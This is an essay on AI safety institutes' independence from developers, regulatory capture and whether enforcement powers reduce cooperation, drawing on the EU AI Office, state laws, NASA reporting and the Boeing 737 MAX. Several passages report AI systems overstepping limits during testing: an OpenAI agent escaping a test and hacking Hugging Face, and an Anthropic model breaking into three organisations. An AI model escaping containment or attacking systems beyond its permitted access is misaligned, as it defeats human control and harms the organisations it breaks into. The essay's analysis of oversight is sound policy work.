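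But OpenAI may not have minded very much. It had already rated both models "Critical" for cyber-attacks, and the institute concluded that the results supported the rating. Finding that a model is extraordinarily capable also helps to advertise it. A harder test of independence is whether the institute will report that a model behaves badly or that its safeguards are weak.

It has done both, in its 2024 findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards and its September 2026 findings on GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks. Neither developer seems to have retaliated. Anthropic later shared several more models before release, and OpenAI must have helped with the December tests, since customers can't switch off the safeguards.

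This record suggests that a 20% chance of losing access would be too pessimistic for the UK institute. It isn't conclusive, because the institute chose which findings to publish. If it held back those most likely to cause a row, the rest would have caused none even if the risk were that high.

Summaries of the AI Security Institute's work can also be diplomatic. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government's announcement of the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, ministers described the institute as working "constructively with companies" and praised "huge strides" in safeguards. The same passage acknowledged that protection "still varies across companies", but did not name the company with the weakest protection, which would be useful information for a customer such as a bank choosing between two chatbots.

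The four-page letter of 29 November 2026 was much blunter. The institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote it to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they warned that current safety techniques "have significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence" that they would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. They were less sure of their warning about AI outpacing human oversight, calling themselves "highly uncertain".

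Developers market their models partly on those techniques, so this was uncomfortable for a partner to put in writing. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the letter's date, and his office still published it on 30 November.

However, the passages that Burnham and Reuters quoted criticise the state of the science and do not single out a company. Criticising the whole field is less risky because it puts no developer at a disadvantage to its rivals. The letter also suited the prime minister, who used it that day to argue for an international agreement on AI. The letter is good evidence that the institute will say things developers may dislike, but weaker evidence that it would say something unwelcome to ministers.

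### Shared staff and developers' money

Staff and money connect the institutes to the developers. Dan Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), thought people allege capture far more often than they prove it. By their standard, a critic must show what the public interest required, that the public body moved from that towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry caused the move. Evidence that an official used to work for a developer does not establish any of these points.

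Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety at the US centre, formerly led work on aligning models at OpenAI, and several senior people at the UK institute came from frontier developers. A past job with a developer can also make an official less secure in their post, as Collin Burns's removal from the US centre suggests.

A future job may matter more than a past one, because an official who hopes to join a developer has a reason not to annoy it. The evidence on this is mixed. Ed deHaan and colleagues, in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), studied lawyers at the American financial regulator who later joined law firms that defend companies. They had generally pursued their cases more aggressively than other lawyers there, perhaps to show how good they were. But Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), found that American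 patent examiners were more generous to the firms that later hired them.

AI developers pay well for people who are good at finding flaws, which gives ambitious testers at the institutes a reason to find them. But developers might also value testers who are discreet about what they find. The prospect of a job at a developer could therefore improve the testing while making the published reports less candid.

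The best-documented recent move to a developer in Britain came from outside the institute. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026 while planning to stay on as chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research with public money. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the minister for AI (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic, and whether some conflicts were too serious to manage by recusal.

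ARIA doesn't test frontier models, so the case isn't evidence about the institute's findings. But the same questions apply to institute staff, who see unreleased models from competing companies. Publishing a list of which staff have recused themselves from which tests would answer some of those questions.

Developers have also funded one of the institute's programmes, the Alignment Project. The institute launched it in July 2025 to give grants to outside researchers who study how to keep AI systems under control. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business were among its first backers. In February 2026 OpenAI pledged £5.6 million, about a fifth of the British government's £27 million figure for the whole fund at the time.

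The donated money goes to universities and other outside groups, not to the teams that test OpenAI's models, and the institute could run its tests without it. The risk is less direct, because an institute that wants the fund to grow will ask the same companies to contribute again, which gives it one more reason to stay on good terms with them. Nobody has shown that a donation changed a test or the wording of a report.

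OpenAI has also asked American policymakers to give the US centre more money and support. The centre badly needs both, but it would be healthier if its budget did not depend on advocacy by a company it tests.

### Other reasons for silence

An institute may say little about a developer for reasons that have nothing to do with goodwill.

Classification is the most respectable explanation. It covers the cyber tests under the June executive order, and the director of the National Security Agency decides when to share those assessments with developers and researchers. The centre has good reason to withhold details that would help attackers, but that reason should apply to Chinese models too, and the centre published Kimi K3's results on building attacks seven weeks after the president signed the order. Officials may think American models are more sensitive because they are more capable, which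 would explain some of the difference in treatment.

Political instruction is the best-supported explanation, at least in the United States. Named officials gave the order in June, and the White House has since drawn the centre's staff closer. In August, Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that another testing body, the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office, had also lost its public reports. This happened even though the office has a legal right to the data it needs and so doesn't depend on weapons makers' goodwill.

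Instruction and industry influence can overlap, since a company might lobby the White House instead of pressuring the testers. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) lists "susceptibility to outside interests" among the reasons to distrust the administration's oversight of AI. The worry is fair, but it remains a suspicion until someone connects a particular company to the June order.

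A staff shortage explains slow or thin reporting better than it explains a sudden stop. The UK institute has more than three times as many staff as the US centre. IFP, an American think tank, found that policymakers rarely got briefings on AI because the government lacked experts, and that the briefings they did get were "high-level and sanitized". The UK institute can also be slow. The Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to de Zoete on 7 September that its July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The delay may be due entirely to the government moving the institute to another department that summer.

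Each explanation should leave different traces.

| Explanation | What it would produce | Records that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Goodwill | Gentler or later reports on developers that control access, especially just before a new model | Drafts before and after developers' comments; dates of access requests |
| Classification | Gaps on the same dangerous subjects for every developer | A list of withheld reports by subject, with the reason for each |
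| Political instruction | Sudden changes on particular dates, with exceptions that suit ministers | Written orders to staff; logs of companies' meetings with officials |
| Small staff | Delays on all subjects, which shrink as the institute hires | Staff numbers and the time from each test to its report |

Most of these records are confidential, but an auditor with security clearance could read them and publish the totals. The most useful record would be a complete list of evaluations, showing the date and developer of each and whether a report followed. If the US centre had tested 30 American models without publishing a report on any of them, but had reported on every Chinese model it tested, a shortage of staff would not be a convincing explanation for the difference.

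The wording of reports is harder to judge from a list. An auditor could remove the companies' names from an institute's raw results and ask outside experts to summarize them. If the experts were consistently harsher than the institute about its partners, but not about Chinese developers, that would be evidence of softening. Testers could also speak for themselves if they had legal protection. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed whistleblower protection among the gaps in Britain's AI rules, and there is a good case for extending it to the institute's staff.

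## Whether legal powers would cost the institutes cooperation

Supporters of partnership predict that developers would tell a regulator less than they tell an adviser. *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper by the Tony Blair Institute and people from industry, universities and civil society, recommended giving the UK institute a basis in law but no regulatory powers. It argued that becoming a regulator would undermine the institute's "trusted position" with companies, and cited NIST and Britain's National Physical Laboratory as bodies that industry respects for their expertise.

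In 2024 nobody could compare this prediction with the experience of a real AI regulator. Since August 2026 the European Union has had one, with power over the same companies.

### The EU's AI Office

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. The developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai, lists the powers it gained on 2 August 2026:

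- to demand documents and information (Article 91)
- to evaluate a model, and to require access to it if necessary (Article 92)
- to order a developer to correct a problem (Article 93)
- to impose fines (Article 101)

The maximum fine for a developer is 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 93 the Commission can also make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But a developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to launch a model, so the EU has not created a licensing system like the one for medicines.

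The act places its heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations has such risk. These developers must test their models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

In Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026), Luca Bertuzzi wrote that the new powers made Brussels "the world's top AI regulator". A few days earlier, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that would evaluate the models had 36 staff. The UK institute has about three times as many technical staff but no legal right to demand access from developers.

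### Who signed the code of practice

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice, written by independent experts, which explains how developers can meet their duties. Developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the act. Those that don't sign have to show this some other way, and the Commission warned that they might receive more requests for information and access.

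OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code went beyond the act. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no leading Chinese developer.

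The three companies that matter most to the UK institute therefore all accepted the safety chapter, which requires them to send the AI Office a report on each of their riskiest models. They may not have liked the idea, since the act would have applied to them anyway and signing was probably the easiest way to comply. But they chose to deal closely with a regulator when they could have kept more distance.

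### The first four months of enforcement

In the year before August 2026, the AI Office could ask developers for information but not punish them. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, described the Office's approach in that period as "very cooperative". Mätzler is a lawyer who represents AI developers in the EU, so this praise comes from the developers' side.

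The office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, says that there were more than 30 recipients and that the copyright requests went especially to firms that had skipped voluntary talks. A blog is weak evidence, but if it is right, the office was already treating firms differently based on how much they had cooperated.

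During the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. An Anthropic model broke into three other organisations during testing. After these incidents, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that it was time for developers to "get their house in order" and that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

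Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office judged the documents insufficient and followed up with legal requests. The office asked about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether any of them affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that a panel of independent scientists contributed questions.

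Officials tried voluntary cooperation first and wanted more than it gave them, which casts some doubt on the idea that goodwill gets an official more than compulsion does. A supporter of partnership could answer that the companies were already holding back because they knew the office could fine them. Outsiders can't tell which view is right without reading both sets of documents.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both answered the legal requests, and by 6 December the Commission was still assessing their replies. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information". It had not fined either company or forced either to hand over a model.

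### What OpenAI reported and what it left out

The act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but does not clearly define how serious an incident must be. OpenAI filed a report about Hugging Face. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubted that the law required one. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, thought it did, but that developers might not have to report similar incidents in future.

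If Hennis is right, OpenAI told a regulator more than it had to, which is the opposite of what the partnership argument predicts. Lawyers often advise clients to report in doubtful cases because a fine for not reporting would be worse than an embarrassing report.

OpenAI was less forthcoming about the next security incident, known as RubyGems. In September a Commission spokesman confirmed that the company had sent no formal report about it, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the incident and was discussing it with OpenAI, which may have believed that it fell below the reporting threshold. Brando Benifei, who steered the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned even of the Hugging Face hack from a company's blog post.

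A gap in the act could make developers much less candid. The act exempts research and testing that a developer carries out before it puts a model on the market, and both of the summer's break-outs happened in tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the act covers such cases. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission may argue that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research. Until the question is settled, a developer's lawyers have good reason to tell the AI Office as little as possible about testing, which is the subject an institute most needs to hear about.

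EU supervision has not stopped developers from cooperating with the UK institute. OpenAI gave the institute GPT-6 Astra about a month after the EU's powers took effect. The missing Mythos 5.1 test probably had more to do with Washington than with the EU's powers. So developers can accept a regulator in one place and still cooperate with testers in another, though this doesn't show how they would treat a single body that did both.

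### Models that did not reach Europe

American companies have delayed or withheld several AI products in Europe, but mostly because of other laws. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its new multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. Its main dispute was with data protection authorities over training on people's posts. Meta later licensed its multimodal Llama models on terms that gave no rights to companies based in the EU. Google released its Bard chatbot in the EU about two months late in 2023, after Ireland's privacy regulator raised questions.

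There is no clear public case of a developer withholding a frontier model because of the AI Act's safety rules. Anthropic did not offer Mythos 5.1 in Europe, but it didn't offer it anywhere else outside the United States either. Outsiders would find it hard to spot a quieter withdrawal because, according to Cornelißen, the Commission has declined to comment on which model versions are available in the EU. A threat to withdraw an optional product with a small European audience is believable, but a threat to withdraw a company's main model is less so, because European businesses pay a lot for it.

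### California and New York

Two American states have tried a milder approach, which requires developers to report but gives the state no right to test. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

These companies must publish a policy for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new frontier model, a report on their assessment of those risks. They must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. They must also send the emergency office a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every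 three months.

The emergency office can keep the reports from the public, which makes it easier for a company to be frank. But the definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, so a model that hacked another company without hurting anyone might qualify only under another heading, or not at all.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. They must report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, but after amendments its duties don't start until 1 January 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how it affects cooperation.

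SB 53 provides a little evidence on whether legal powers would reduce cooperation. Voluntary testing continued throughout the law's first year, and the US centre signed agreements with more developers. The law may slightly encourage cooperation, because large developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, and a developer that turned the institutes away would have less to report.

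However, California's law requires developers to provide documents rather than access to their models, and it doesn't let the state block a release. The largest penalty is $1 million per violation, which a company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in every 26 minutes. If developers had stopped cooperating over a law this mild, it would have been a very bad sign, but their continued cooperation is only weak evidence of how they would respond to a stronger one.

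### Persuasion with penalties in reserve

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out the best-known theory of how cooperation and punishment fit together in *Responsive Regulation*. They thought regulators should nearly always begin with persuasion, because it costs little and many managers want to do the right thing. An inspector who starts with fines wastes that goodwill and teaches the firm to hide things.

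If persuasion fails, the regulator moves up one step at a time. It might send a warning letter, then fine the firm, prosecute it, suspend its licence and finally revoke it. If the firm starts cooperating again, the regulator returns to persuasion and doesn't hold the earlier resistance against it. Ayres and Braithwaite drew these steps as a pyramid because most cases should end at the bottom. They argued that the severe penalties at the top keep most cases there, because a firm may well ignore persuasion if it can do so safely.

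The penalties also protect firms that cooperate willingly. A developer that delays a model for a month to fix a flaw may lose customers to a rival that wouldn't have fixed it. The developer has less to lose by delaying if it knows the regulator would make the rival wait too.

On this theory, the UK institute has only the bottom of the pyramid. The US government had the opposite problem in June 2026, when it went almost straight from worrying about Anthropic's models to imposing export controls. The EU's approach is closer to what Ayres and Braithwaite proposed. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer before demanding access to a model or ordering a change, and the Commission can make any promises the developer offers legally binding.

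Whether penalties make a company more or less candid depends a lot on what the law punishes. Suppose a developer finds a flaw in a model it has released, and reporting and repairing it would cost £10 million. If the developer hides the flaw, there is a 20% chance that someone will find out, which would cost the developer £20 million in repairs and lost business.

| What the law punishes (invented numbers) | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of hiding |
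|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £10m | 20% × £20m = £4m |
| Having the flaw, with a £30m fine | £10m + £30m = £40m | 20% × (£20m + £30m) = £10m |
| Hiding the flaw, with a £100m fine | £10m | 20% × (£20m + £100m) = £24m |

A developer that cared only about money would hide the flaw in the first two cases. Fining it for the flaw increases the extra cost of reporting, compared with hiding, from £6 million to £30 million, so supporters of partnership are right to worry about that kind of law. But the developer would report the flaw if the law punished only concealment.

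The last result holds only if detection is likely enough. With these numbers, a developer does better by not reporting once the chance of being found out falls below 10 ÷ 120, or about 8%. A regulator with too few staff to notice unreported problems would get letters from developers' lawyers but not honest reports.

### Evidence on responsive regulation

The most relevant study, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's *Coerced Confessions* (2008), examined a programme in which the US Environmental Protection Agency reduced penalties for companies that reported their own violations of environmental law. Plants were more likely to report violations if they had recently faced an inspection or another enforcement measure, and also if the agency gave them immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. A regulator with the power to punish companies therefore learned more from them, provided it was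 lenient with those that came forward.

But companies may disclose violations selectively. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico studied the same programme in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) and found that the violations companies disclosed were typically minor compared with those the EPA found itself. An AI developer might likewise report small flaws and withhold one that could delay a launch. The institutes also have no agreed limit for how much a chatbot may help a would-be poisoner, whereas the EPA's inspectors could measure pollution against a written limit.

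Tests of the full theory have given mixed results. In *Testing Responsive Regulation in Regulatory Enforcement* (2009), Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen and Christine Parker studied how Australia's competition and consumer regulator dealt with businesses. They found little sign that the regulator made its enforcement tougher or milder in response to what firms did. Where it did, they found slight evidence that firms behaved better afterwards. They found clearer evidence that fair and respectful treatment improved firms' attitudes, but did not find that it changed their behaviour.

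Robert Baldwin and Julia Black raised a different problem in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008). A regulator controlling a potentially catastrophic risk may not be able to escalate step by step, because the catastrophe could come before the second step. An inspector can give a mine owner another month to fix a ventilation fan, but a regulator can't give a developer another month to fix a flaw in a model whose weights it is about to publish.

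The sanction at the top of the pyramid may also be too drastic to use. If hospitals and banks depend on a model, ministers will hesitate to switch it off, and its developer will know this. The threat is more believable before release, when nobody depends on the model yet.

### Confidential reports to NASA

American aviation has tried to encourage candour about mistakes by keeping the regulator out of the discussion. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a Virginia mountain while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when it was safe to descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

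The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots, set up a reporting programme in 1975 and promised some immunity. Pilots did not fully trust it because the FAA could also discipline them. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the reports and created the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA still pays for most of it.

A pilot who makes a mistake can send NASA a description of it. NASA's analysts may call the pilot with questions, then remove identifying details and return the form's identification strip. They look for patterns in the reports and warn the FAA and the airlines about hazards. The FAA has agreed not to use the reports against the people who file them, except in cases of accidents or crimes. NASA has received more than two million reports.

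The NASA reporting system only partly supports keeping the UK institute away from enforcement, because pilots write to NASA partly to protect themselves from FAA penalties. If the FAA discovers an accidental violation some other way, it will generally waive the penalty for a pilot who reported it within ten days and has a clean recent record. The waiver is only worth having because the FAA can suspend a pilot's licence. So the system depends on a tough regulator as well as a neutral body that receives the reports.

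In 2001, Denmark made failing to report certain aviation incidents an offence, while promising not to punish people for mistakes they reported promptly. Reports from air traffic controllers rose from about 15 in the previous year to more than 900 in the first year of the new system. The system also made reports confidential, so the increase can't all be credited to the legal duty, but the duty plainly didn't deter people from reporting.

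The comparison with AI has two serious weaknesses. There are hundreds of thousands of American pilots, so NASA can hide a pilot's identity by deleting a name and a flight number. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so most experts could guess which one wrote an anonymous report about, say, a model that hacked Hugging Face. Pilots also report slips they regret, whereas a developer that releases a model despite a known flaw has made a business decision, and few people would want to give it immunity for that.

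NASA also needs only the pilot's account, while an institute needs access to the model, often for weeks and with its safeguards off, which an anonymous form can't provide. The NASA system is a better guide to dealing with a developer's employees than with the developer. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for people who work with developers to report violations. A neutral body that took such reports in Britain might hear about problems that a company's official contacts would prefer to describe later or in milder terms.

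### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA's dealings with manufacturers went much worse. The agency has long authorised aircraft makers' employees to do part of its certification work, because it could never hire enough engineers to check everything on a new airliner. These employees are supposed to represent the FAA while working for the manufacturer.

Boeing designed the 737 MAX in a hurry to compete with a new Airbus. It added software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down automatically and relied on a single sensor at a time. Late in the design, Boeing let MCAS change the tail's angle by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, instead of 0.6. Important FAA officials didn't learn of the change. Boeing also persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

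In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading caused MCAS to push down the nose of a Lion Air plane repeatedly until it crashed into the sea. The FAA let the MAX keep flying, although it had estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019 after a similar failure. The two accidents killed 346 people.

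The House of Representatives' transport committee published its investigation in September 2020, blaming Boeing for concealing information and the FAA for "grossly insufficient oversight". In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who did certification work, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

Both sides of the AI argument can use this case. The FAA had every power that the UK institute lacks, including the power to refuse certification, and still failed because it relied on people whose employer wanted the plane approved. To make much use of a legal right to information, officials need to know what to ask for.

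The 737 MAX is also a case of a company telling a regulator less because the regulator could hurt it. If the FAA had required simulator training for MAX pilots, Boeing would have owed Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount on every plane. Boeing might have told the truth about MCAS to a research body without legal powers, which couldn't have cost it anything, but that body couldn't have stopped the plane.

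It is encouraging that the institutes, unlike the FAA, run tests with their own staff and software. But if a law required a small new AI regulator to approve dozens of models a year, the regulator would probably start accepting developers' own test results, as the FAA did with Boeing's.

Air crashes are also unusually easy to learn from. Investigators recovered the flight recorders, traced both crashes to the same software and gave regulators around the world a reason to ground the plane within days of the second. If a model gave useful advice to someone who later spread a disease, investigators might never link the outbreak to the model. Checks before release therefore matter more for AI than for aircraft, though AI testers have far weaker standards to check against.

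### What Britain could enforce against American firms

The FAA and Boeing were in the same country, but a British regulator would have trouble collecting a fine from an American developer, because American courts generally won't enforce a foreign government's penalties. It would have to rely on what the company has in Britain, mainly its offices, bank accounts and customers.

4chan, an American message board, has almost none of these. In October 2025 Ofcom fined it £20,000 for failing to answer requests for information under the Online Safety Act. 4chan had already sued Ofcom in an American court, and its lawyer said it would not pay. Ofcom can ask British courts to order internet providers to block a site, but blocking 4chan would not get Ofcom the information.

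The leading frontier developers have far more to lose in Britain than 4chan does, but their earnings there still limit how large a fine they would be willing to pay. Suppose a developer makes 5% of its £20 billion revenue in Britain, or £1 billion a year. The maximum fine under the Online Safety Act, 10% of global revenue, would be £2 billion. If the developer expected such fines regularly, it would do better to leave.

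The EU can set a lower maximum fine and still deter a developer more. If the same developer made 20% of its revenue there, it would have £4 billion a year of sales to protect, and the largest fine under the AI Act would be £600 million. These revenue shares are invented, and a company would compare the fine with lost profits rather than sales, but the EU's larger market is an advantage. A sensible British law would use modest fines that grew if a developer kept refusing, as Ayres and Braithwaite would also recommend.

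Companies usually have options between obeying an order and leaving the market. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there. It restored access four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data. The order worked because the changes were cheap and many other countries might have asked for them next.

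Britain had less success with Apple. In early 2025 the Home Office secretly ordered the company to provide access to encrypted data that users store online. Apple instead stopped offering its strongest encryption to British users, so they lost some security and the Home Office didn't get the access it wanted. American officials objected strongly, and in August the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. Newspapers later reported a new order, limited to British users' data.

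An order to hand over an unreleased model would fall between these two. Developers already give the UK institute such models, so they would object far less than Apple did to a backdoor in its encryption. But the White House has shown that it cares which foreigners see American models first, and it might treat a British order as an attack on American companies. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory.

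A developer that left Britain to avoid testing would lose its sales there to rivals, and it might have to move researchers who don't want to go. Leaving would be especially hard for Google DeepMind, because many of its scientists work in London. The departing company would also still face supervision by the AI Office in Brussels.

Britain could give developers less reason to leave by asking for little that they don't already provide. The UK institute could accept the risk reports that developers write for the EU, and otherwise require only the access to models that it has already had in practice. The government could also make testing a condition of selling AI to the public sector. It would not need an American court to enforce this condition, because a developer that refused would lose the contract.
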